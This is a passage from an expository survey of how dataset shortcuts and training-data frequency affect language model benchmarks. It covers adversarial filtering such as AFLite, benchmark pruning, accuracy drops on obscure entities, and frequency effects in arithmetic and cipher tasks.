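Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced AFLite, an automatic filter for patterns like these, in *WinoGrande* (2019). They were making a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems about what a pronoun refers to. In one problem, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large. In the twin problem, "it" is too small, so the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The twins are nearly identical, which is supposed to prevent a program from guessing by word association.

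Crowd workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of twins, and other workers checked them, which left about 53,000 valid problems. The researchers used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model of the time, and then discarded them. They had RoBERTa convert each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers that represents its content. AFLite then worked as follows:

1. Pick 10,000 problems at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict the answers from these numbers.
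2. Have the classifier predict the answers to all the other problems.
3. Do this 64 times with different random selections. Score each problem by the share of its predictions that were right, counting only classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. Remove the 500 problems with the highest scores, leaving out any that score below 75%.
5. Start again with the remaining problems. Stop when a round removes fewer than 500 or when only 10,000 are left.

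This left 12,282 problems. In one of the discarded pairs, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A classifier can learn to match the positive word with the thing the monkey loved and the negative word with the thing he ignored. It can learn this pattern from problems about entirely different things, even though neither word favours balls or blocks in general.

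Sakaguchi and colleagues also tried filtering by PMI. They measured how differently the problems with each answer were distributed along the main axis of RoBERTa's embeddings, where zero means no difference. PMI filtering lowered this value from 2.53 to 2.42, while AFLite lowered it to 0.12. The comparison favours AFLite because AFLite filters on the same embeddings, but it still shows that word counts missed most of the difference the embeddings captured.

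On the filtered test set, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa 79.1%. RoBERTa scored 50%, the same as guessing, when it was given only the words around the pronoun's position. To reach 79.1%, it trained on about 41,000 problems, including those that AFLite had removed. It did no better than chance when it trained only on the 9,248 filtered training problems, but scored 74.7% with about 10,000 problems from the unfiltered training set. RoBERTa must therefore have learned something from the removed problems that also works on the ones AFLite kept, so the removed problems were not merely examples of a shortcut.

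The filter also weakened the original protection against word association, because it sometimes removed only one problem from a twin pair. About a third of the remaining problems have no twin.

### Is a filtered set hard only for the model that filtered it?

If RoBERTa's representations determine which items stay, the remaining items may be hard for RoBERTa in particular. Other models would then look better by comparison, even if they relied on shortcuts just as much. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence on this in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They applied AFLite to SNLI three times, using a different model's representations each time, then trained and tested several models on each filtered version.

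| Tested on SNLI | Unfiltered | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

ESIM is the weakest of the three models and RoBERTa the strongest. The ESIM that did the filtering and the one tested used different word representations. Every filter lowered every model's score by at least 13 points, and the ranking of the models never changed. The filtered sets are therefore harder for models in general. The smaller training set explains little of the drop. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when the researchers randomly cut the training data to the same size, compared with 62.6% after filtering with its own representations.

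The objection is still partly right. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on the unfiltered data, by 5.6 points on data filtered with RoBERTa, and by 9.6 points on data filtered with BERT. Each model does relatively worse on the set it helped filter, and the choice between them as the filter changes RoBERTa's lead by 4 points. That is a small part of the overall drop, but it would be enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

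Human accuracy also fell, by 10.3 points with the RoBERTa filter. Le Bras and colleagues measured it from five annotators' labels for each item, so the drop means that the filter tends to keep items that people disagree about. They acknowledge that the filter may also remove questions that are simply easy.

*ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lets the designer judge whether a word pattern belongs to the task. The software lists patterns by how many items they cover and how often they predict the right label, much like the support and confidence of the rules in VQA-CE, and then shows the matching items. Human review avoids deleting easy but typical items, but the software finds only patterns that it can express as one or two words and their positions.

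### Keeping the pattern in training and out of the test

Filtering is meant to remove a pattern from the whole dataset. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) argue that this only makes the remaining patterns harder to notice. They do the opposite, removing the items that break the pattern from the training set and the items that follow it from the test set. A model then has to learn the task from examples in which the shortcut nearly always works.

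They used three automatic methods to find the items that break a pattern:

- **Hard to learn:** the items for which a model has the lowest confidence in the right answer, averaged over the course of training.
- **Partial input:** the same measure, but for a model that sees only part of each item, such as the hypothesis.
- **Minority label:** the items whose label differs from that of most similar items. "Similar" means that a trained model represents them in similar ways.

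They applied these methods to three inference datasets and to QQP, a set of question pairs where the task is to spot duplicates. A large model trained on all of MultiNLI scored 90.4% on the ordinary test. The table shows its accuracy on the items that break each pattern, followed by how much further accuracy fell when such items were missing from training, averaged across datasets and models.

| Method | MultiNLI accuracy after full training | Average further loss |
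|---|---|---|
| Hard to learn | 59.9% | 10.1 points |
| Partial input | 79.7% | 15.8 points |
| Minority label | 71.9% | 31.8 points |

The last column is better evidence of a shortcut than a split gap because it compares scores on the same test items. If those items are inherently hard, that affects the scores after both kinds of training. For example, the hard-to-learn method produced the hardest MultiNLI test but the smallest further loss, so many of its items are probably hard for reasons other than the missing training examples.

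The minority-label method has a weakness similar to VQA-CP's. In each group of similar items, the training set keeps only the most common label and the test set keeps only the others. QQP has two labels, so a model that recognised the groups could get every test item right by reversing the label it had learned for each group. The large loss therefore reflects both the model's reliance on the pattern and a test in which the pattern is always wrong.

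Returning a few of the missing items to the training set helped a lot, but further improvement required many more. Standard methods for reducing bias helped little or not at all.

### Training a model on the test questions

The methods so far mostly look for patterns in a dataset that has its own training set. Many recent benchmarks consist only of test questions, which may still contain patterns of their own. Brown and colleagues look for these by training a language model on the test questions themselves, without the images or videos. They use cross-validation, which prevents the model from simply memorising the answers:

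1. Divide the test questions into five parts at random.
2. Train a language model on the text and answers of four parts.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth part.
4. Repeat this with a fresh copy of the model for each part, so that every question is answered by a copy that has not seen it.

Designers can train a model on the text alone and measure how well it answers the questions overall. Each question also gets its own score, the model's confidence in the right answer. Designers can then remove a batch of the most guessable questions, retrain the model and recalculate the scores, because removing some questions can change how guessable the others are.

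| Benchmark | Before training, text only | After training, text only |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains generate their questions from templates. VSI-Bench asks about the layout and contents of rooms shown in videos. Over half of its counting questions have an answer of 3 or less, so a model can score well by always answering "2". In its questions about the order in which objects appear, a clock is always fourth if the right answer includes one. When a CV-Bench question asks which of two objects is closer and one of them is a keyboard or clothes, that object is always the right answer.

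Some of the patterns are facts about the world. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without seeing it. Brown and colleagues count this as a shortcut even though the knowledge is accurate, because their definition depends on whether the question still requires the video. Answering from such knowledge defeats the purpose of a visual test.

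High scores after this training show that the patterns exist, but a model that never saw the test could not have learned that clocks come fourth. To find out whether models pick up such patterns from ordinary training data, the researchers generated 10,000 similar questions about other videos and used them to fine-tune LLaVA-Video-7B, a video question-answering model. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without the video, although this doesn't prove that the model didn't use the video when it had one.

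The researchers then made VSI-Bench-Debiased by removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. If the remaining questions depend more on the video, the difference between scores with and without the video should grow.

| Model | Original, with / without video | Debiased, with / without video | Change in difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-S | 66.1% / 46.9% | 58.3% / 32.3% | +6.8 points |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1% / 44.7% | 48.7% / 32.0% | +4.3 points |
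| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3% / 32.5% | 38.4% / 25.1% | +0.5 points |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 36.7% / 25.9% | 31.3% / 20.3% | +0.2 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9% / 27.0% | 29.6% / 21.2% | −0.5 points |

The difference grew most for the two models with the highest text-only scores, as expected if they had learned the patterns. It hardly changed for the other models, so their scores fell mostly because the remaining questions are harder. Removing the same number of questions at random left the fine-tuned model's difference at 12.4 points on average, so having fewer questions does not explain the increase to about 16.7.

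However, these results come from hand-written filters for each type of question, and automatic pruning did less well. Automatically removing the same number of questions of each type raised the fine-tuned model's difference only to about 14.6 points. Removing the 1,000 most guessable questions regardless of type did not change the difference. On MMMU, removing the 100 most guessable of 900 questions had about the same effect as removing 100 at random.

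Pruning also changes what the benchmark covers. The hand-written filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The original version had 378 medium questions and 217 easy ones, while the debiased version has 54 medium and 212 easy. A model's overall score can therefore change because of the new mix of questions as well as the missing shortcuts.

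The choice of model matters here even more than it did for AFLite. Brown and colleagues compared the language model with a random forest, a simpler method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, using features such as how often each object is the right answer. Of the 200 VSI-Bench questions that the language model selected for removal, only 68 were among the 1,000 that the random forest selected. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 39. Even for two language models of similar size, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, the lists of the 1,000 most guessable questions overlapped by only about 60%. The researchers conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

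## What does a drop on less popular entities show?

Language models answer questions about famous people, places and works more accurately than questions about obscure ones. This drop has at least two possible causes. The model may have seen the fact too rarely to learn it, or it may be using a shortcut, choosing an answer that is famous or often appears alongside the subject. For example, a model that answers that the capital of Canada is Toronto may never have learned that the capital is Ottawa, or it may be picking the city that appears most often in text about Canada. The answer is marked wrong in both cases, so the score doesn't distinguish between them.

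### PopQA: questions sorted by page views

The researchers behind *When Not to Trust Language Models* built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, to cover less popular entities than earlier question sets did:

1. They took random facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. The facts covered 16 relations, such as occupation, place of birth and director.
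2. They put each subject into a fixed template for its relation, such as "Who was the director of ...?" Every object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation counts as a right answer.
3. They recorded the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a measure of its popularity.

The ten tested models are now obsolete. The best, GPT-3 davinci-003, got 35% right overall but only 19% on the 4,000 least popular questions. GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16% on those questions, so larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. The correlation between page views and correct answers was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for the small GPT-Neo-1.3B. The smaller model answered fewer questions about famous subjects correctly, so its accuracy had less room to fall on obscure ones. Its lower correlation therefore does not mean it was more robust.

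The trend also depended on the relation. Accuracy rose with popularity for questions about directors, but for questions about countries it was high at every popularity level. The researchers suggest that models were using surface clues, such as the subject's name. A Japanese-sounding name, for example, is a good clue to nationality even if the model has learned nothing else about the person. Here the shortcut narrows the gap between the splits, because it works as well for obscure people as for famous ones.

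The researchers also tried retrieval, searching Wikipedia for a relevant paragraph and adding it to the question. With davinci-003, this corrected wrong answers on 17% of the questions and made correct answers wrong on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the first group but only 14% of the second. Retrieval helped most with less popular subjects and sometimes lowered accuracy on popular ones. The best system reached 46.5% accuracy by searching only when a subject's page views were below a threshold.

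The gain from retrieval suggests that models often failed because they lacked the fact, not because they misunderstood the question. But they could still have been relying on a shortcut, since a retrieved paragraph that states the right answer could also overcome a model's preference for a more familiar answer.

### Counting documents that mention both entities

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted mentions in the training text instead of relying on page views. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

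The researchers used entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The counts were rough. Of 300 matching documents the researchers read, one per question, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

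Accuracy rose steadily with the number of documents that mentioned both the question entity and the answer entity. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both entities, and over 55% when around 10,000 did. Counts of the question entity alone or the answer entity alone also correlated with accuracy, but not among questions where the two shared fewer than five documents. A subject's fame therefore seems to help mainly because famous subjects appear more often with the answers to questions about them.

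Questions about rare facts might also be inherently harder. To check this, the researchers measured how well people answered questions from another set, Natural Questions, when given the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, and so did GPT-Neo models when given the right paragraph. So the rare questions were no harder to understand, but this doesn't test whether the facts were harder to remember.

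The researchers then changed the training data:

1. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text.
2. They sorted TriviaQA questions by their number of matching documents, in ranges such as 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000, and picked 100 questions from each range.
3. They deleted every matching document for those questions, about 30% of C4.
4. They trained a second model on what was left and compared the two models on the same questions.

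The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. Both models did poorly on questions with few matching documents, and the difference between them was small. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the questions stayed the same. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that would not explain why the drop was concentrated in questions with many matching documents.

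However, deleting these documents removes both the statement that Dante was born in Florence and the frequent pairing of the two names. A model would lose accuracy whether it had learned the fact or had only learned to associate "Dante" with "Florence". The experiment therefore shows that the documents matter, but not what the model learned from them.

### How researchers count exposure now

Researchers now often count mentions with a full-text index such as infini-gram, which takes work to build but can then find any phrase without searching the whole text again. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used infini-gram to index the full training data of two OLMo models. The data is public and contains 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Indexing it took seven days on 16 large computers.

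An entity's exposure was the number of times its name or one of its name variants appeared. Some variants are ambiguous ("US" is a name for the United States, but "us" is also a pronoun), so the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove those that could refer to something else. They measured exposure for 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, locations, organisations, works of art and products), then kept the 200 least exposed and the 200 most exposed of each type.

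They also had the OLMo models judge how popular the entities were, either by scoring each from 0 to 1,000 or by choosing the more popular of two. The table gives rank correlations with exposure, averaged over the five types.

| Measure | All entities | Lowest exposure | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
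| 7B model, choices between pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, choices between pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The correlations in the first column are high largely because the entities come from the two extremes of exposure. A measure that ranked every high-exposure entity above every low-exposure one, but ordered each group randomly, would have a correlation of 0.75, and the correlation for page views is only slightly higher. Among the least exposed entities, page views are almost useless as a guide to exposure, which is a problem for benchmarks that use them to rank obscure subjects.

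Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments of popularity follow exposure more closely than they follow page views. But they report correlations only with exposure, so they do not compare the judgments with page views directly. They also measured only these judgments, not the models' recall of facts.

Name counts can also be wrong because a text can mention an entity without naming it, or use the name for something else. "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, and an article about the team may just call it "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by labelling the entities in English Wikipedia, using its hyperlinks, entity linking and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to.

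They then checked whether the passages they found for an entity mentioned it. Over 97% did, even for entities with many passages. The figure was 84% when searching for the entity's exact name, and only 27% when searching for all its name variants and ignoring capitalization. Adding variants can therefore make a count less accurate.

The same team trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on this text and recorded which entities appeared at each training step. When they tested a model on PopQA, the best predictor of accuracy was the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, ahead of page views and counts of either entity alone. This supports the findings of Kandpal and colleagues with much cleaner counts.

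But frequency did not fully determine which facts the model learned and retained. The largest model learned 8% of facts in stretches of training where they appeared at most ten times, and forgot 5.2% in stretches where they appeared over 1,000 times. For common facts, correct answers were also associated with passages that named both entities instead of using words such as "he". These models are small, were trained only on Wikipedia, and answered just 7.4% of PopQA correctly overall, so larger models may learn differently.

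The training data for most commercial models is secret, so researchers have to substitute page views or counts from a public collection. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), for example, used counts from the Pile for several models trained on other data. Kandpal and colleagues provide some support for this practice. They counted documents for TriviaQA questions in five collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections. However, TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 matching documents. Collections that agree on those facts can still differ on rare entities, such as one that appears five times in one collection and never in another.

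### Do newer models still do worse on obscure entities?

In 2023, *Head-to-Tail* found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama 2 fell from the most popular entities to the least. Even for the most popular entities, GPT-4 scored only 48% on general-knowledge questions. In more recent benchmarks, models write freely about an entity instead of answering a single question.

One of these is RiDiC, introduced in *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models, divided by page views into head, torso and tail, each accounting for a third of its category's views. The head contains only 81 of the about 41,000 rivers with an English Wikipedia page. The researchers asked three models to write about each entity, split the text into separate claims (about 25 to 34 per entity in English), and had a language model check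 each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the share of claims that the entity's own page supported.

| Model | Rivers, head / torso / tail | Disasters, head / torso / tail | Cars, head / torso / tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58 / 42 / 25% | 72 / 70 / 43% | 53 / 48 / 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 / 45 / 27% | 74 / 70 / 42% | 58 / 49 / 35% |
| GPT-5 | 74 / 63 / 50% | 88 / 85 / 63% | 77 / 72 / 63% |

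GPT-5 did better everywhere, but it still had gaps of 14 to 25 points between head and tail. Part of each gap may come from how the claims were checked. Obscure entities tend to have short Wikipedia pages, which are more likely to leave out a true claim. When the researchers added other pages from a Wikipedia search, GPT-5's gaps shrank to 13 points for rivers, 14 for disasters and 8 for cars.

The smaller gaps are not necessarily the right ones. They shrank mostly because scores on famous entities fell, and extra evidence should not make a true claim less true. The checker received only the five paragraphs that seemed most relevant, so less useful text may have replaced the paragraph that supported the claim.

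A test of river lengths avoids this problem by comparing the numbers in the models' answers with Wikidata. GPT-5's root-mean-square error rose from 51 km for head rivers to 99 km for tail rivers, even though popular rivers are generally longer. Wikidata also contains mistakes, such as giving the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles where Wikipedia had 156.

Which entities count as obscure depends on the measure. The correlation between English and Chinese page views was 0.62 for rivers but 0.16 for disasters. Rare entities are also more likely to share a name with something else. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. A model that describes the famous one when asked about the one in Argentina makes a different mistake from one that has no information about either river.

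Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, prompted models to list all the facts they could about an entity as short statements. They compared these statements with Wikipedia articles and web documents to measure precision (the share of statements that the texts supported) and recall (the share of facts in the texts that the statements covered). For their popularity test, they grouped entities by their number of Wikidata statements (under 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or more) and sampled 200 entities from each group.

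| Model | Precision, low / middle / high popularity | Recall, low / middle / high popularity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.0 / 64.2 / 62.2% | 34.0 / 34.0 / 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.4 / 42.8 / 48.0% | 35.4 / 36.8 / 47.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.4 / 43.0 / 43.4% | 9.2 / 9.2 / 8.6% |

For more popular entities, DeepSeek V3.2 covered more facts and a larger share of its statements had support. GPT-5.4 also covered more facts, but a smaller share of its statements had support. Llama 4 Scout hardly changed on either measure, and its small differences could easily be chance because each figure comes from 500 sampled statements or facts. Its recall was so low even for popular entities that there was little room for a drop, as with the small models on PopQA, so its flat result doesn't show that it handles obscure entities well.

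Recall in this test also depends on how many facts a model lists. The prompt included a hint that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones only 5 or 10. A model that followed this hint would list fewer facts about less popular entities, regardless of how many it had learned. In another experiment on the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 left out facts at lower reasoning effort that were already available to it. Allowing more effort raised its recall from 17.2% to 30.6%, mainly because it listed more statements and left fewer entities blank.

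### A missing fact or a more familiar answer?

These tests show that models give less accurate or less complete information about obscure entities, but most do not show which wrong answers the models tend to give. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) examined the wrong answers. They tested GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and three smaller models on simple facts. All four were trained on the Pile, so the researchers could count how many of its documents contained both the subject and each possible answer.

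| Question | Right answer (shared documents) | GPT-J's answer (shared documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Where was *La Promesse* created? | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

Kang and Choi call this co-occurrence bias, a preference for words that often appear with the subject over the correct answer. The Bell Labs error is the table's best example of a shortcut, because the model had 1,744 documents from which it might have learned the right answer. The Yutaka Abe error is much weaker evidence, because only 14 documents mention both Abe and Kyoto, and the model may never have learned where Abe died. Tokyo is also a reasonable guess for someone who appears to be Japanese.

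If the right answer seldom appears with the subject in the training data, many wrong answers will appear with it more often. A model that gives one of these wrong answers is therefore not necessarily using a shortcut. To establish a shortcut, an evaluation would have to show that the model chooses them more often than it would by making plausible guesses.

Kang and Choi tested a prior-only baseline that always picked the candidate appearing in the most documents with the subject. When they limited the candidates to answers that were correct for some question about the same relation, the baseline got about 60% right, as did GPT-J under the same limit. So a model can score high on common facts by knowing only which names appear together. But the baseline and GPT-J could have gotten different questions right.

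Larger models scored higher overall but still did worse when the right answer rarely appeared with the subject in the Pile. This was also true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the Pile was only a stand-in for their training data. The researchers then fine-tuned models on a set of facts, leaving out those whose subject and answer often appeared together. The models learned the rare facts in that set but did no better on other rare facts. Missing knowledge would explain this, since a model can't learn where Yutaka Abe died from facts about where other people died.

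*UniArk* (2024) left the subject out of the question, so that the model saw only a template such as "... was born in". Answers that ranked high without the subject also tended to rank high with it, which suggests that some errors come from a general preference for certain answers. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) asked models for the identifier codes of concepts in formal vocabularies. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, they tended to give codes for concepts that are common on the web. GPT-4 was also more accurate on common concepts, but its errors showed no such tendency, so a model can do worse on rare items without favouring common ones in its mistakes.

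Invented entities offer another check, because a model cannot know facts about something that does not exist. Giordano and Razniewski included 100 of them, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 made 213 statements about 22 of these, DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91. Some statements may only repeat the name, for example that the Valdora Strait is a strait. The rest must come from general patterns, and a model could use the same patterns to fill in what it does not know about a real but obscure river.

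A drop on a benchmark that requires an immediate answer may also overstate how much knowledge a model is missing, because the model may have stored facts that it fails to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that the strongest had stored nearly all the facts tested, and that the main problem was recall. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not give directly. The gains were largest in difficult cases, including facts about obscure entities.

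A model may also store a word association rather than the fact itself. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models trained on plain statements learned word associations more readily than facts. These associations were enough to answer simple questions but not to reason further with the fact. Models learned knowledge they could use more flexibly from texts that only implied the fact, where word association didn't help. Correct answers to simple questions, such as those in PopQA, can therefore hide the same weakness that appears in Kang and Choi's errors.

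### CommonWhy: the same reasoning about less popular entities

A model could fail on a question about an obscure entity because it lacks a fact or because the reasoning is harder. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) tried to keep the reasoning the same while varying popularity in CommonWhy, a set of 15,000 "why" questions. One question is why the German politician Katarina Barley would not need a visa to attend the 2024 Champions League final in London.

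The researchers started with general rules. One rule is that people do not need a visa for an event if the host country exempts citizens of their country. GPT-5.1 generated new rules based on examples from older datasets, and two people discarded any that did not make sense. The researchers then searched Wikidata for people, events and countries that fit each rule. Human annotators added other valid answers, such as Barley's diplomatic status.

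Finally, they split the questions into equal head and tail halves by how many Wikidata triples the entities had. Both halves use the same rules. GPT-4o judged whether a model's explanation matched at least one accepted answer.

| Model | Head | Tail | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
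| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |

Every model did worse on the tail, but the gaps are much smaller than those on RiDiC. With 7,500 independent questions in each half, the margin of error on a gap would be about 1.6 points, so the gaps for o3 and DeepSeek V3.2 could be due to chance. Popularity also explains little of the overall failure rate. DeepSeek V3.2 got more than half of the questions wrong even for popular entities.

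"Why" questions may keep the gaps small because they already state the outcome, and a model can often guess a common reason for it. Someone who has never heard of Katarina Barley could still suggest that her nationality exempts her from needing a visa. However, popular entities have more facts in Wikidata, which may widen the gaps by giving the annotators more answers to accept.

The researchers also tested a method that has GPT-5.1 draft claims and then corrects them against Wikidata, which contains all the facts needed. The gap between head and tail scores grew from 3.4 to 6.1 points, because the method raised the head score to 62.3% and slightly lowered the tail score to 56.2%. If missing facts were the only cause of the gap, and the method reliably supplied them, the gap should have closed. However, the method may have failed to find or use the right facts.

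CommonWhy makes it less likely that harder reasoning explains the gap, although frequency could affect reasoning in other ways, as research on arithmetic suggests. It does not record how often a model's wrong explanations would fit a more famous entity, so it cannot separate a missing fact from a preference for a familiar answer. Researchers have tested that preference more directly by asking models to compare entities after changes to the models' training data.

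## Do reasoning scores depend on how common the terms are?

A model may fail on a question about an obscure politician because it never learned the facts. But multiplying 23 by 18 takes the same steps as multiplying 24 by 18, so a model that has learned them should do about equally well on both, however often each number occurs in its training data. Researchers have looked for frequency effects in arithmetic, ciphers, database questions and logic problems, and found large effects in some tests and none in others. The common items were sometimes easier for reasons other than frequency.

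### Multiplying common and rare numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often pairs of numbers appeared within five words of each other. They then asked the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", combining about 100 first numbers with each second number from 1 to 50. Most prompts began with a few solved examples.

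They measured the split gap between the most and least frequent 10% of terms. They calculated it in several ways, for example by ranking the first numbers by how often each occurred overall or how often it occurred near the right answer. The table gives GPT-J's results.

| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy | Gap, by first number | Gap, by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
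| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points | 82.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6% | 16.4 points | 31.0 points |
| Addition written as "#" | 16 | 26.2% | 38.5 points | 49.9 points |

In the last row, the model has to work out from the examples that "#" means "plus".

A gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J's accuracy was at least 77.6% for the ten or so most common first numbers and at most 22.4% for the least common. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

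However, the most common numbers in ordinary text tend to be small or round, and these are also the easiest to multiply. People make fewer mistakes with 2 or 10 than with 87. A model that had learned the procedure but made occasional errors would therefore also be more accurate on common numbers. The comparison of 24 with 23 is more convincing because the numbers are almost the same size. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate with 24, the more common of the two, but the researchers chose this one pair as an illustration.

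Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim and may have missed other explanations. They suggest that a gap of zero may be necessary, though not sufficient, to show that a model reasons. That standard seems too strict, since a person who makes more mistakes with 87 than with 10 would fail it.

The researchers also asked GPT-J to convert units of time, this time ranking the numbers by how often each occurred near the unit. With 16 solved examples, GPT-J converted years to months with 56.7% accuracy and a gap of 58.7 points. It converted decades to years with 100% accuracy and no gap. Multiplying by ten only requires adding a zero, so GPT-J may have learned a rule that works for any number. But there can't be a gap when accuracy is perfect, and with only two examples, GPT-J converted decades to years with 76.5% accuracy and a gap of 38.8 points.

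On the task of converting months to weeks, accuracy rose from 30.1% with 2 examples to 84.5% with 16, while the gap grew from 8.5 to 43.4 points. The extra examples helped more with common numbers than with rare ones. These gaps are less precise than those for multiplication, because only about ten of the 100 test questions fall at each extreme of frequency.

GPT-J is small by current standards and had to answer without working through the steps, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model multiplies.

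### A common cipher and a rare one

A better test would compare tasks that differ in frequency but not in difficulty. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts.

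Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common than the others in C4, the web text collection that Kandpal and colleagues also used. A shift of 1 is the natural first example in an explanation, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on online message boards use 13. The researchers encoded 100 sentences from a news site with every shift. In each prompt, they told GPT-4 the shift and gave it an example sentence with its encoded version.

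| Shift | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | 51% |
| Any other | under 3% |

Difficulty cannot explain this pattern. A shift of 2 needs less counting than a shift of 3, and a model that could apply the general procedure to shifts of 1 and 3 should also manage 2. GPT-4 must have learned something specific to the common shifts, perhaps which letter replaces which. Frequency doesn't explain everything either, because a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4 but has the lowest of the three high scores. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data, which is secret, may contain a different mix of documents than C4.

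The low score on a shift of 2 may be a case of missing skill rather than a shortcut. A second experiment came closer to a shortcut by keeping the shift at 13 and changing only how predictable the decoded sentence was. The researchers made three versions of each sentence:

- **High probability:** the original, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- **Medium probability:** the same sentence with some words replaced by unlikely ones of the same length, such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
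- **Low probability:** the medium version with all but the first and last words shuffled.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of high-probability sentences but only 13% of low-probability ones. When reversing the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one.

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

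For a cipher, only one output fits the input. P(input | output) is zero for every other sentence, so how common the right sentence is should not matter. But a model that decodes imperfectly gives several sentences some chance of fitting, and P(output) then favours the more common ones. Similarly, someone with a blurred view of a blue rose is more likely to call it red. The researchers claim only that a model's answers should look as if it calculated these two terms, not that it actually does.

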